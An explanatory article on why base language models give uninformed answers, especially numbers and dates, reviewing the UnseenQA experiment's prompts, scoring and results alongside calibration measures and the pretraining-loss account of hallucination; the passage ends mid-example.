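# Why base language models answer questions about numbers and dates when they do not know

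## What does it mean for a base model to be overconfident?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict how documents continue, using a very large collection of them (books, news articles, code, forum threads). The result is a base model. To make a chatbot, developers train the base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

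A base model will often give a definite answer to a question even when its training text never contained the fact. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) claim in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* that base models overestimate their knowledge when a question asks for a number or a time. They base this on a test of 26 models with questions about future events and invented people. The base models gave specific answers more often to questions about numbers and times than to other kinds of question.

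The word "overestimate" could refer to two faults. A model may answer when it should decline, or it may put too much probability on the answer it gives. The test by Zheng and colleagues counted only the first fault. Either fault can occur without the other because of how a base model produces an answer.

### How a base model produces an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure picks one token and appends it, the model computes fresh probabilities for the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the procedure stops. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the answer *a* has *n* tokens and *q* is the text before it, then

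$$P(a \mid q) = P(a_1 \mid q) \times P(a_2 \mid q, a_1) \times \dots \times P(a_n \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

To get an answer from a base model, researchers write text that an answer would naturally continue. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used a prompt with a line announcing a multiple-choice question and its answer, followed by the question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". They then measured the probability of each letter as the next token. Zheng and colleagues used an open-ended prompt that began with an instruction to answer directly and to say "unsure" if the answer was unknown, and ended with the question and the label "ANSWER:".

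A prompt of that kind with no worked examples is called a zero-shot prompt. A few-shot prompt puts some solved questions before the real one, which show the model what form a reply takes. Zheng and colleagues used four solved questions, and in one setting the answer to two of them was "unsure". The instruction has less effect on a base model than on a chatbot, because a base model treats it as one more line of the document and has never been rewarded in training for obeying it.

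The decoding procedure also affects which answer the model gives. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. That answer is not necessarily the most likely one, because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole sequence. Suppose a model writes a year as two tokens, and the first is "19" with probability 0.6 or "20" with probability 0.4. The most likely second token is "52" after "19", at 0.3, and "01" after "20", at 0.9. Greedy decoding produces 1952, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and misses 2001, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

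Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, first adjusts the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely tokens, and near zero the result is the same as greedy decoding. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more even.

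Greedy decoding prints a date with a probability of 2% the same way it prints one with a probability of 98%. Repeated sampling can reveal the difference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a chat model, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Any one of those answers would have looked like a recalled fact on its own.

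### What instruction tuning adds

Instruction tuning is further training on example requests and responses. Developers often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's judgements of its responses. Zheng and colleagues group models with and without this extra step together as "fine-tuned" models. The tuned model still predicts tokens. According to Anthropic, developers make an assistant by having the model complete the assistant's turns in a dialogue with a user.

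The dialogue is formatted with a chat template, which marks where each turn begins. Comparing a base model with a chatbot therefore changes both the model and the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated these changes by running three versions of each model: the base model, the tuned model with the base model's plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. Many other comparisons of base and tuned models don't test the tuned model with the plain prompt, so a difference in behaviour could come from either the tuning or the template.

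### Three things called confidence

In the simplest, behavioural sense, a model is confident when it gives a specific answer rather than abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test built around questions that a model should not answer directly, counts replies as abstention if they say "I don't know" or "I can't say", or if they point out a problem in the question. It does not count replies that accept the question as written and answer it without adequate caveats.

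Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. The reply does not show it, but researchers can read it from the token probabilities or estimate it by sampling many replies and counting how often each answer appears. Both methods are harder to use when an answer can be worded in several ways. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are the same answer, but the model assigns each string its own probability. For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed their models a list of lettered options and read the probability of the letter. For open questions, they used an indirect measure called P(True). They gave the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true".

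Stated confidence is the percentage or phrase that a model writes when a prompt asks how sure it is. *ConfTuner* (2025), which describes a method for training models to report their confidence, points out that "Confidence: 80%" is a sequence of tokens like any other output. Decoding does not copy the answer probability into it.

These senses of confidence can disagree. Suppose a prompt asks for the birthday of a real village schoolteacher whose date of birth appears nowhere in the training text. The model spreads its probability almost evenly over the year, with 14 March slightly ahead at 0.4%, so greedy decoding outputs "14 March". In the behavioural sense the model is fully confident, because it gave a date instead of abstaining. But its answer probability is close to the lowest a leading date could have, since a perfectly even spread would put 0.27% on each of 365 days. If the prompt then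 asks how sure the model is, it might reply "90%" or "10%", but either way the probability of 14 March was 0.4%.

Something similar happens in real models, at least in instruction-tuned ones. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had four such models answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence. Later each model saw its answer again and either committed to it or abstained. Kumaran scored each measure of confidence by how often it ranked a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. Answer probability, adjusted for calibration, scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and ratings in words scored between 0.53 and 0.65. On the same scale, the ratings predicted whether the model would commit to its answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct, by a median of 0.13. For answer probability,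 the median difference was about 0.02.

A model needs some rule for deciding when to abstain based on its answer probabilities, and the natural candidate is a threshold. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked for one by giving tuned models four-option questions with a fifth option to abstain. The models abstained less often when they had more confidence in their original choice, and a threshold described this pattern well. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activity directly. Shifting it towards high confidence lowered the abstention rate, and shifting it towards low confidence raised it. A tuned version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few for the analysis, so even a tuned model may hardly ever use the option. The experiments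 included no base models, so they leave open whether a base model has any such threshold.

Where the threshold ought to sit depends on the cost of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues propose a marking scheme that makes the cost explicit. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points for some chosen *t*. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

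$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9 a mistake costs nine points, and only an answer with better than a 90% chance is worth giving. With *t* at zero a mistake costs nothing, and "14 March" is the right thing to print. So the schoolteacher's birthday is an overconfident answer under one scheme and a sensible guess under the other. Zheng and colleagues fixed the standard through their prompt, which asked for "unsure" in place of a guess.

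### Calibration

It takes many answers to tell whether a model's answer probabilities are too high. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70% are right. Kalai and colleagues borrow the comparison with a weather forecaster, for whom it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

A model can be well calibrated without knowing the answers. Suppose the model from the schoolteacher example is asked for the birthdays of thousands of equally obscure people, and it answers every time without knowing any of the dates. If it puts about 0.27% on each date and is right about once in 365 tries, it is very well calibrated. So a low rate of abstention does not by itself show that a model's probabilities are wrong. Base models often do well on multiple-choice calibration tests.

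The usual summary of such a test is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts *N* predictions into *M* bins by their confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions in it that turned out right:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of predictions in bin *m*, acc is their accuracy and conf their average confidence. Suppose that a model gives 100 answers and that two bins are enough. The high bin holds 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, and 45 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.75. The low bin holds 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.30, and 14 are right, an accuracy of 0.35. The ECE is

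$$0.6 \times |0.75 - 0.90| + 0.4 \times |0.35 - 0.30| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11$$

The model was overconfident in the high bin and slightly underconfident in the low bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) adds up both gaps regardless of their direction, so you have to check the bins to tell whether an ECE of 0.11 reflects overconfidence.

ECE also depends on how each study calculates it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width and counted the probability of every answer option. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each, and for ECE counted only the option that the model ranked highest. The ECE values in these two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

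### Ignorance and faulty recall

Wrong answers also have different causes. Zheng and colleagues call a fact unseen knowledge if it is absent from a model's training data and the model could not infer it from that data. A specific answer to a question about such a fact is an uninformed answer. But a model can also get a question wrong when it has learned the answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separate these errors from those made when the model does not hold the correct answer in its parameters. They found that errors despite knowledge are common across models and datasets.

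*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests the distinction between encoding a fact and knowing it. By its definition, a model has encoded a fact, such as that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, if it gives the right answer more than half the time when the prompt reproduces the passage where the fact originally appeared. The model knows the fact if it also meets that threshold on four differently worded questions, two asking for the club and two for the band. On 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95–98%, but without intermediate reasoning they could not recall 25–33% of the facts. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has not encoded the fact, though the proportions may not carry over to base models or obscure subjects, because these models were tuned and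 Wikipedia is a source that developers favour.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a looser criterion and counts knowledge as accessible if any equivalent phrasing or decoding setting produces the correct answer, provided that the prompt adds no hints. A model may also err by repeating a familiar misconception, rather than by guessing or failing to recall the answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites this as a reason not to assume that every incorrect response is a random guess.

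A wrong year on an ordinary trivia question could have any of these causes. Questions about future events and invented people rule out faulty recall, because the model has nothing to recall, so every specific answer is uninformed. For future events, this holds only if the model's training text predates them. Zheng and colleagues wrote their questions in April 2024, and one set asks who won bronze medals at that summer's Paris Olympics. A model trained on text from after the Games may have learned the answer.

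## What did the UnseenQA experiment do and find?

Zheng, Lapata and Pan wanted to know whether a language model could replace a knowledge base, a store of facts that people and programs can look up. A good knowledge base returns the right entry if it has one and nothing otherwise. To test for both behaviors, they put together two sets of 3,000 questions. SeenQA covers facts that the models had almost certainly met in training, and UnseenQA covers facts that they could not have met. The claim about numbers and dates comes from UnseenQA, but the SeenQA results help explain it.

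### The questions

The SeenQA questions come from three existing datasets: Natural Questions, which collects web queries; TriviaQA, which uses quiz-league questions; and PopQA, which focuses on obscure subjects. Wikipedia text from 2018 or earlier covers the answers, and pretraining data commonly includes Wikipedia. Zheng and colleagues dropped questions that began with "why", had several different answers or needed an answer longer than five tokens. They also dropped questions whose answers change over time, which they identified using GPT-4.

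For UnseenQA, the researchers wrote 20 templates and filled in each one 150 times. The templates cover five answer types, including numbers, times, people and locations, with four templates and therefore 600 questions per type. Five templates ask about events that had not yet happened. For the one about bronze medallists at the Paris Olympics, the researchers used 150 events from the official programme, and for those that needed a country or region, they used 150 names from the list of National Olympic Committees. The other fifteen templates ask about invented people whose names do not appear on the internet. For example, one question asks who Noah Catherine Cooper's mother is.

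Any specific answer to an UnseenQA question counts against the model. This is strict for questions about future events, because a person can sometimes forecast well without knowing the outcome. For example, "0" is a sensible answer to how many gold medals a very small country will win at the next Olympics. But any name given for Noah Catherine Cooper's mother would only be a guess.

### The models and the prompts

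Of the 26 models, twelve were base models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 1, three of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3, two sizes of Google's Gemma, Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's Phi-2. The other fourteen were fine-tuned. Eight were tuned versions of the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral base models, so the two can be compared directly. The remaining six were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and five sizes of Flan-T5, an older Google model. The newest of the 26 came out in April 2024, and the latest training cutoff the paper lists is December 2023, so none of them could have been trained on reports of the Paris Games.

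Each model answered under three prompts, which shared the instruction to say "unsure" and differed only in their examples. The zero-shot prompt had no examples, the four-shot prompt had four with definite answers, and the third prompt had two with definite answers and two with the answer "unsure".

For each test question, the researchers retrieved the most similar examples from a stock of 280 answerable questions and another of 40 unanswerable ones. All 40 unanswerable questions and 80 of the answerable ones came from the UnseenQA templates, with the answerable ones filled in with subjects whose answers were known. If the researchers spread these evenly over the 20 templates, each template had four answerable examples and two unanswerable ones. A question about the mother of an invented person would then tend to follow questions about the mothers of real people, each answered with a name,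 which is strong evidence for a base model that a name should come next.

### How the scoring works

The main score on UnseenQA is the uninformative rate, or UR. It includes three kinds of response. Some responses admit ignorance, with "unsure" or "I do not know", or with a remark that an AI cannot predict the future. Others get stuck in a loop, such as the same word over and over or an endless list of letters. The rest contain nothing relevant. Examples of these include an empty string, a scrap of HTML and the line "noah catherine cooper's mom is ________", where the model seems to have continued the text as a worksheet. If *U* of *N* responses are uninformative, then

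$$\mathrm{UR} = \frac{U}{N}$$

and a higher value is meant to be better, because the model gave fewer uninformed answers.

The second score concerns how firmly a model sticks to a wrong answer. Zheng and colleagues generated alternatives that resembled the model's answer and then put the question again in multiple-choice form, with an extra option for "unsure". The model is consistent if it picks the answer it gave before. In outline, its consistency on wrong answers is

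$$C = \frac{\text{multiple-choice tests in which it picks its earlier wrong answer}}{\text{all multiple-choice tests on its wrong answers}}$$

On UnseenQA every specific answer counts as wrong, so *C* covers all of them. The paper then combines the two scores in a measure called IUR:

$$\mathrm{IUR} = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{UR}) \times C$$

Suppose a model has a UR of 0.2 and a *C* of 0.5. Out of 1,000 questions, it gives specific answers to 800 and is consistent on 400 of those. These 400 answers are both uninformed and consistent, so the IUR is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. A model with a UR of 0.6 that is consistent on every specific answer also scores 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6. The first model answered 80% of the questions and the second answered 40%, so you cannot work out from the IUR alone how often a model declined.

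A model can also get a better IUR by being bad at multiple-choice questions. With five options, a model that chose at random would pick its earlier answer 20% of the time. The base version of Llama 2 7B did so only 9% of the time on UnseenQA. On SeenQA it picked its own *correct* answers just 50% of the time, against 83% for the 13-billion-parameter version, so it probably had trouble with the format. Its zero-shot IUR was still 0.969, slightly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 0.957. UR is the more useful score for judging whether models answer when they should decline, although it has a similar weakness.

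### Base models and their tuned versions

The tuned models gave far fewer uninformed answers. The table shows the uninformative rate on UnseenQA, as a percentage, for the eight base models that had a tuned counterpart. "With unsure" refers to the prompt in which two of the four example answers were "unsure".

| Model | Base, zero-shot | Base, four-shot | Base, with unsure | Tuned, zero-shot | Tuned, four-shot | Tuned, with unsure |
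|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 67.3 | 5.3 | 66.6 | 60.3 | 98.6 | 99.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.8 | 6.0 | 71.2 | 71.3 | 96.1 | 94.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 18.2 | 13.0 | 95.1 | 98.1 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.7 | 6.5 | 89.0 | 80.0 | 69.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 32.1 | 25.9 | 87.6 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 88.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 13.6 | 81.7 | 76.5 | 93.8 | 79.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 28.2 | 2.8 | 56.1 | 88.6 | 99.9 | 99.3 |
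| Gemma 7B | 12.7 | 8.7 | 68.9 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

In the zero-shot setting, these base models average 33% and the tuned ones average 80%. Llama 2 7B is the only pair in which the base model scored higher. With four ordinary examples, the base models' average falls to 10% and the tuned models' average rises to 91%.

Tuning did not guarantee a high rate. The two smallest Flan-T5 models, which are tuned, had zero-shot rates of 8% and 6%. The next size up, with 780 million parameters, scored 100%, but it was also uninformative on about 94% of the SeenQA questions. A model that declines every question scores 100% on UnseenQA, so a high score means little unless the model also answers the questions it can.

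Models that knew more facts did not reliably decline more often either. Zheng and colleagues took each model's share of correct answers on SeenQA, subtracted its share of wrong ones, and compared the result with its uninformative rate on UnseenQA. Across the 26 models, the correlation was 0.27 in the zero-shot setting and 0.34 with four ordinary examples, neither of which was statistically significant. With the "unsure" examples, it rose to a statistically significant 0.62.

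### Were the base models declining at all?

Zheng and colleagues point out that, without "unsure" examples in the prompt, the base models often produced loops or irrelevant text, so an uninformative response from a base model may have nothing to do with caution. They sorted the uninformative responses from Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B by kind. In the zero-shot setting, no single kind made up more than 61% of the Llama 3 base model's uninformative responses. It gave uninformative responses to 10.7% of the questions, so it admitted ignorance on at most 6.5% of them. The corresponding maximum for Gemma 7B is just under 10%. The uninformative responses from the tuned versions were all admissions of ignorance.

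The SeenQA results support the same conclusion. If a base model's uninformative responses came from some sense of what it did not know, they should be much rarer on questions about facts in its training data. Each SeenQA response was correct, wrong or uninformative, so the uninformative share is 100% minus the other two. This table gives simple averages over all twelve base models, rounded to whole percentages.

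| Prompt | UnseenQA: uninformative | SeenQA: uninformative | SeenQA: correct | SeenQA: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 30 | 23 | 40 | 37 |
| Four-shot | 10 | 3 | 46 | 51 |
| Four-shot with two "unsure" | 73 | 36 | 34 | 30 |

In the zero-shot setting, the base models' uninformative rate differed by only seven percentage points between unseen and seen questions. Llama 1 13B was uninformative on 24.6% of the unseen questions and 24.5% of the seen ones. Gemma 7B was uninformative more often on seen questions (21%) than on unseen ones (13%). The eight tuned models in the earlier comparison averaged 80% on unseen questions and 22% on seen ones. The sizes of these gaps are only a rough guide, because the two sets differ in wording and subject as well as in whether the models could have learned the answers. Still, much of the base models' zero-shot rate seems to reflect how often they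 failed to produce any answer, so it is hard to treat it as a measure of how well they recognised when they did not know.

*Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) found that some models still had relevant knowledge when they answered "unsure". When the researchers filtered out uninformative tokens, they recovered a substantial number of correct answers that the first round of decoding had hidden. An uninformative response alone therefore doesn't show that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge.

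This problem makes the base models look better than they were, because a loop or an empty string raises a model's score. If the scoring had counted only explicit admissions of ignorance, the base models would have done no better in any setting and much worse in the zero-shot setting. The finding that base models usually give uninformed answers therefore still holds. The comparison between types of question is less reliable, because some types may produce more loops and blanks than others.

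### Adding "unsure" examples

The four ordinary examples made the base models less likely to give an uninformative response. The average rate of these responses on UnseenQA dropped from 30% to 10%, and Phi-2 was the only base model whose rate went up, from 13.8% to 14.8%. Specific answers mostly replaced the loops and blanks. On SeenQA, the average share of correct answers rose from 40% to 46%, but the share of wrong answers rose more, from 37% to 51%.

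Replacing two of the four examples with questions answered "unsure" had a much larger effect. The average rate on UnseenQA rose to 73%, with Llama 2 70B going from 13% to 95% and Llama 3 8B from 6.5% to 89%. The paper breaks down the responses for two base models, and every uninformative response they gave under this prompt explicitly admitted ignorance. The base version of Llama 3 8B also declined more often than its tuned version, which scored 79%. So a base model can answer "unsure" in the right place if the prompt shows it that this is a possible answer, though stating this in an instruction had much less effect.

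It is less clear to what extent the models had to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The prompt for an UnseenQA question probably contained two very similar questions about invented people or future events, both with the answer "unsure". A model could score well by copying the answer from the example most similar to the question. But the prompt also contained two examples with definite answers, which may have come from the same template. In that case, copying would not always give "unsure", and a model would need some way to distinguish real names from invented ones to do consistently well.

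The results vary a lot between models. With "unsure" examples, Llama 2 70B was uninformative on 95% of unseen questions and 34% of seen ones. Llama 1 7B was uninformative on 55% and 44%, so it mostly just said "unsure" more often whatever the question. Even the large gap for Llama 2 70B may overstate its ability to tell the questions apart. UnseenQA questions have close matches among the 40 unanswerable examples and ordinary trivia questions do not, which alone could make "unsure" a more likely continuation for UnseenQA questions.

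Compared with four ordinary examples, the "unsure" examples reduced the average share of wrong answers on SeenQA by 21 percentage points, but they also reduced the share of correct answers by 11 points. Under the marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose, the "unsure" examples raise the average base model's SeenQA mark if the penalty for each wrong answer is more than about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 35%.

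### Larger models

Zheng and colleagues conclude that larger models do better on seen knowledge and worse on unseen knowledge. Their results clearly support the claim about seen knowledge. The claim about unseen knowledge is based mainly on IUR, which falls as base models get larger in both the zero-shot and four-shot settings. They attribute the worse performance to larger models being more consistent, including when they are wrong. Across the 26 models in the zero-shot setting, consistency on correct answers and consistency on wrong answers had a correlation of 0.81.

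In the zero-shot setting, the uninformative rate fell with model size for Llama 2, from 67% to 43% to 18%, and for Gemma, from 28% to 13%. It rose for Llama 3, from 11% to 32%, and for Llama 1, from 23% at the smallest size to 38% at the largest. With four ordinary examples, the largest model in each of these four families had the highest rate. For example, Llama 1 65B gave an uninformative response to 19% of the questions, while the two smaller versions did so for less than 5%.

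Two features of the analysis could explain why the paper's summary is gloomier than these figures. First, the researchers sorted the models into small, medium and large groups that contain different model families. Gemma, for instance, comes only in 2-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions, so it has no model as large as the biggest Llamas. Second, consistency depends partly on skill at multiple-choice questions, which small base models often lack. As Llama 2 grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters, its consistency rose from 9% to 38% on uninformed answers, but also from 50% to 84% on correct answers. A larger model may select its uninformed answers again more often simply because it is better at finding them in a list.

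Larger base models may be more likely to repeat the same uninformed answer, so agreement between two replies may not mean the answer is correct. This result does not show that larger models answer more often when they should decline.

### Numbers and dates

Zheng and colleagues broke down the uninformative rate by answer type and found that most of the twelve base models had "significantly lower" rates on questions that called for a number or a time. They report no statistical test to support "significantly", and they do not link the finding to any one of the three prompts.

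The difference is one of degree. Because each answer type has 600 questions, a model's overall rate is the plain average of its rates on the five types. With four ordinary examples, the average base model had an overall rate of 10.4%. Even if its rate on numbers and times had been zero, its average rate on the other three types could not have been higher than

$$\frac{5 \times 10.4\%}{3} \approx 17.3\%$$

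So it still gave a specific answer to at least 83% of the questions about people, places and the remaining type. In the zero-shot setting, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 50% for the other three types. Base models also answer questions about invented people's families and home towns too readily, but the paper claims that they answer even more readily when the question calls for a number or a time.

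That claim depends on the uninformative rate measuring the same thing for each type of question, and it may not. Suppose a base model never admits ignorance, but continues 20% of the questions about people and 5% of the questions about years with a blank line or a loop. Those responses would count as uninformative, so the model would appear four times as cautious about people, even though it was not cautious about either. The worksheet line about Noah Catherine Cooper's mother is a response of this kind to a question about a person. A year is short and has a fixed form, so a base model may be less likely to fail in this way when the answer is a year.

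Separating the two explanations requires the share of explicit admissions of ignorance for each answer type. The paper breaks down uninformative responses by kind and the uninformative rate by answer type, but it does not report the kinds of response within each answer type. The prompt with "unsure" examples is the best place to look, because all of the charted base models' uninformative responses to it were real admissions. A gap between numbers and people under that prompt would be much better evidence that when the models decline depends on the answer type.

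The paper does not break down consistency by answer type, so the comparison also does not show whether base models stick to a number more consistently than to a name when they do not know the answer.

### Four templates for each type

The 600 questions for each answer type come from four templates, with 150 questions per template. Questions from the same template differ only in the name, country or event inserted, so a model is likely to treat them in much the same way. Unusual behavior caused by the wording of a single template can therefore shift the rate for its answer type by up to 25 percentage points.

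Statisticians allow for this kind of clustering with a formula for the effective sample size. If *n* questions come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between responses within a group, then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

Here *n* is 600 and *m* is 150. The paper doesn't report the correlation within templates, but if it were 0.1, for example, the 600 questions would carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. For a true rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points with 600 independent questions, but about 15 points with 38. If the correlation were 1, the effective sample size would be 4, the number of templates.

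Agreement between the models is limited evidence. They were all tested on the same templates, so an awkwardly worded question about a person could produce blanks in most of them. Several of the models are also closely related, such as the three sizes of Llama 2.

The answer types also differ in what their questions are about. The five templates about future events are numbers 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 in the paper's list. If the list covers the types in order, with four templates each, then one type has two of these templates, another has three, and the other three types have only questions about invented people. A model might respond differently to an Olympic event than to an unfamiliar name, regardless of the answer type.

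A made-up case shows how much this could matter. Suppose a base model has an uninformative rate of 10% on future events and 40% on invented people, and the answer type makes no difference at all. On a type with three templates about future events and one about invented people, its rate would be

$$0.75 \times 10\% + 0.25 \times 40\% = 17.5\%$$

Its rate would be 40% on an answer type whose questions were all about invented people. The breakdown would then show a gap of 22.5 percentage points between answer types, due entirely to the subject matter.

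A better design would keep the wording and the topic fixed and change only what the model could know. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a procedure that replaces the person, place or work in a real factual question with a fictional one of the same kind and leaves every other word unchanged. For example, "In what year was Marie Curie born?" might become the same question about a character from a novel. The original question serves as a control, because if the model answers it normally, an odd response to the fictional version can't be due to the wording.

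The procedure could be adapted to compare answer types by asking several questions about each name, such as when and where the person was born, who their parents were, and how many siblings they had. Zheng and colleagues already had some material for this, including 80 answerable questions built from the UnseenQA templates, but they used these as examples in prompts and took the seen questions in the test set from the trivia datasets.

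### Using the test on newer models

All 26 models date from April 2024 or earlier, and none of the base models has more than 70 billion parameters. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison between answer types with base models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap between numbers and other answers has changed in newer models.

Anyone who repeats the test will have to replace some of the questions. If a newer model was trained on the Paris medal results, the original scoring would count its correct answers as failures. The templates about future events make up a quarter of UnseenQA. Removing them without replacement would leave the answer types unbalanced, and if the templates are listed in order by type, one type would have only a single template left. The questions about invented people should stay usable for longer, but publishing a dataset puts its names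 online, where developers may collect them as training text. New names would avoid that problem and are easy to invent.

New questions about future events are harder to design well. One example is *LUMOS* (2026), which compares how OLMo 2 models handle seen and unseen knowledge. Its main analysis keeps only the unseen questions that the models failed to answer. This removes questions whose answers the models could work out, but it also biases the sample by selecting for the models' own failures. A second version keeps every question about events after the training cutoff, though some of those may be answerable from older knowledge. In both versions the models were less accurate and less consistent on unseen questions, but the size of the gaps depended on which questions were included.

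## Why does a base model answer at all when it has nothing to recall?

In the UnseenQA test, base models given four ordinary examples in the prompt gave specific answers to about 90% of the questions on average, although they could not have known any of the answers. The most likely explanation is that pretraining trains a model to predict what people write, and people rarely write a question about someone's birthday and follow it with "I don't know".

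### From the training objective to an answer

During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model to lower a quantity called the cross-entropy loss. If *p* is the distribution of the training text and *p̂* is the model's distribution, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

Each piece of text adds a penalty that depends only on the probability the model gave it, not on whether the text is true. The lower the probability, the larger the penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for text the model gave a probability of 50% and 4.61 for text it gave 1%.

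A model can therefore predict text well and still write false statements. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence saying that a woman called Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is making a good prediction. But if a model writes such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because it has no record of who ate what.

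The same objective determines how often a model abstains. Suppose that the training text contains many questions about people's birthdays, and that a date follows 98% of them and "I don't know" follows the other 2%. Suppose also that nothing in a question indicates which kind of reply comes next. If the model gives abstention a probability of *q*, this choice adds an average of

$$-0.98\,\ln(1-q) - 0.02\,\ln q$$

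to the loss. The lowest possible value is about 0.10, at *q* = 0.02. A cautious model with *q* at 0.9 would have a loss of 2.26. Pretraining therefore pushes the model to abstain about as often as the text does.

The 2% figure is invented, but there are good reasons to expect the real one to be low. Someone who doesn't know a birthday usually leaves it out instead of writing that they don't know it, so a model has no such admission to learn from. People who write quizzes and FAQs normally know the answers. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about a prompt that begins to name "the 15 Elves of San Salami", who do not exist. A model is unlikely to continue with an admission of ignorance, because its training data does not contain retractions of that kind.

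The prompt makes an answer likely even if the model has never seen the fact. In the example, 98% of the probability goes to dates, and the model divides it among them using only the wording and type of the question. This division is its answer prior. For an unknown person's birthday, the prior might be close to even, at about 0.27% per date. For the name of Noah Catherine Cooper's mother, it would probably favour women's names that are common in English, perhaps with the surname Cooper. Such a prior can be a sensible prediction of what a document would contain and still be nearly useless as a source of facts.

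Decoding then turns the prior into one definite answer. Sampling at a temperature of 1 produces a date 98% of the time. Greedy decoding can also produce a date, even though "I don't know" has a probability of 2%, which is higher than that of any complete date, because it chooses one token at a time. If dates begin with the month, the probability of "March" is the total for 31 different dates, about 8.3%, which is higher than the probability of the first word of "I don't know". The model then has to pick a day, and it prints something like "March 14".

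This account also fits the effect of the "unsure" examples in the UnseenQA test. The examples did not change what the base models knew, but they made the document look like one where some questions go unanswered, and the models declined far more often.

### Generating statements and checking them

A base model can give false answers even if every sentence in its training data is true. Kalai and colleagues show in their 2025 paper that, even with such data, a model that predicts text well will make errors on facts it could not learn.

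Their argument connects writing a valid statement with recognising one. They sort all plausible statements into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. A model's error rate, err, is the total probability that it gives to *E*. They then imagine a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half of the examples are valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise labels it an error. If err_iiv is the share of examples it gets wrong, then

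$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives to the same statements.

An example with birthdays shows where the inequality comes from. Suppose the text mentions 1,000 people equally often, and for each person it gives the correct date 98% of the time and "I don't know" 2% of the time. Each person has two valid statements and 364 false ones, so |*V*| is 2,000, |*E*| is 364,000 and |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.0055. Suppose also that a model has learned 500 of the birthdays. For the other 500 people, it still gives a date 98% of the time, with all 365 dates equally likely.

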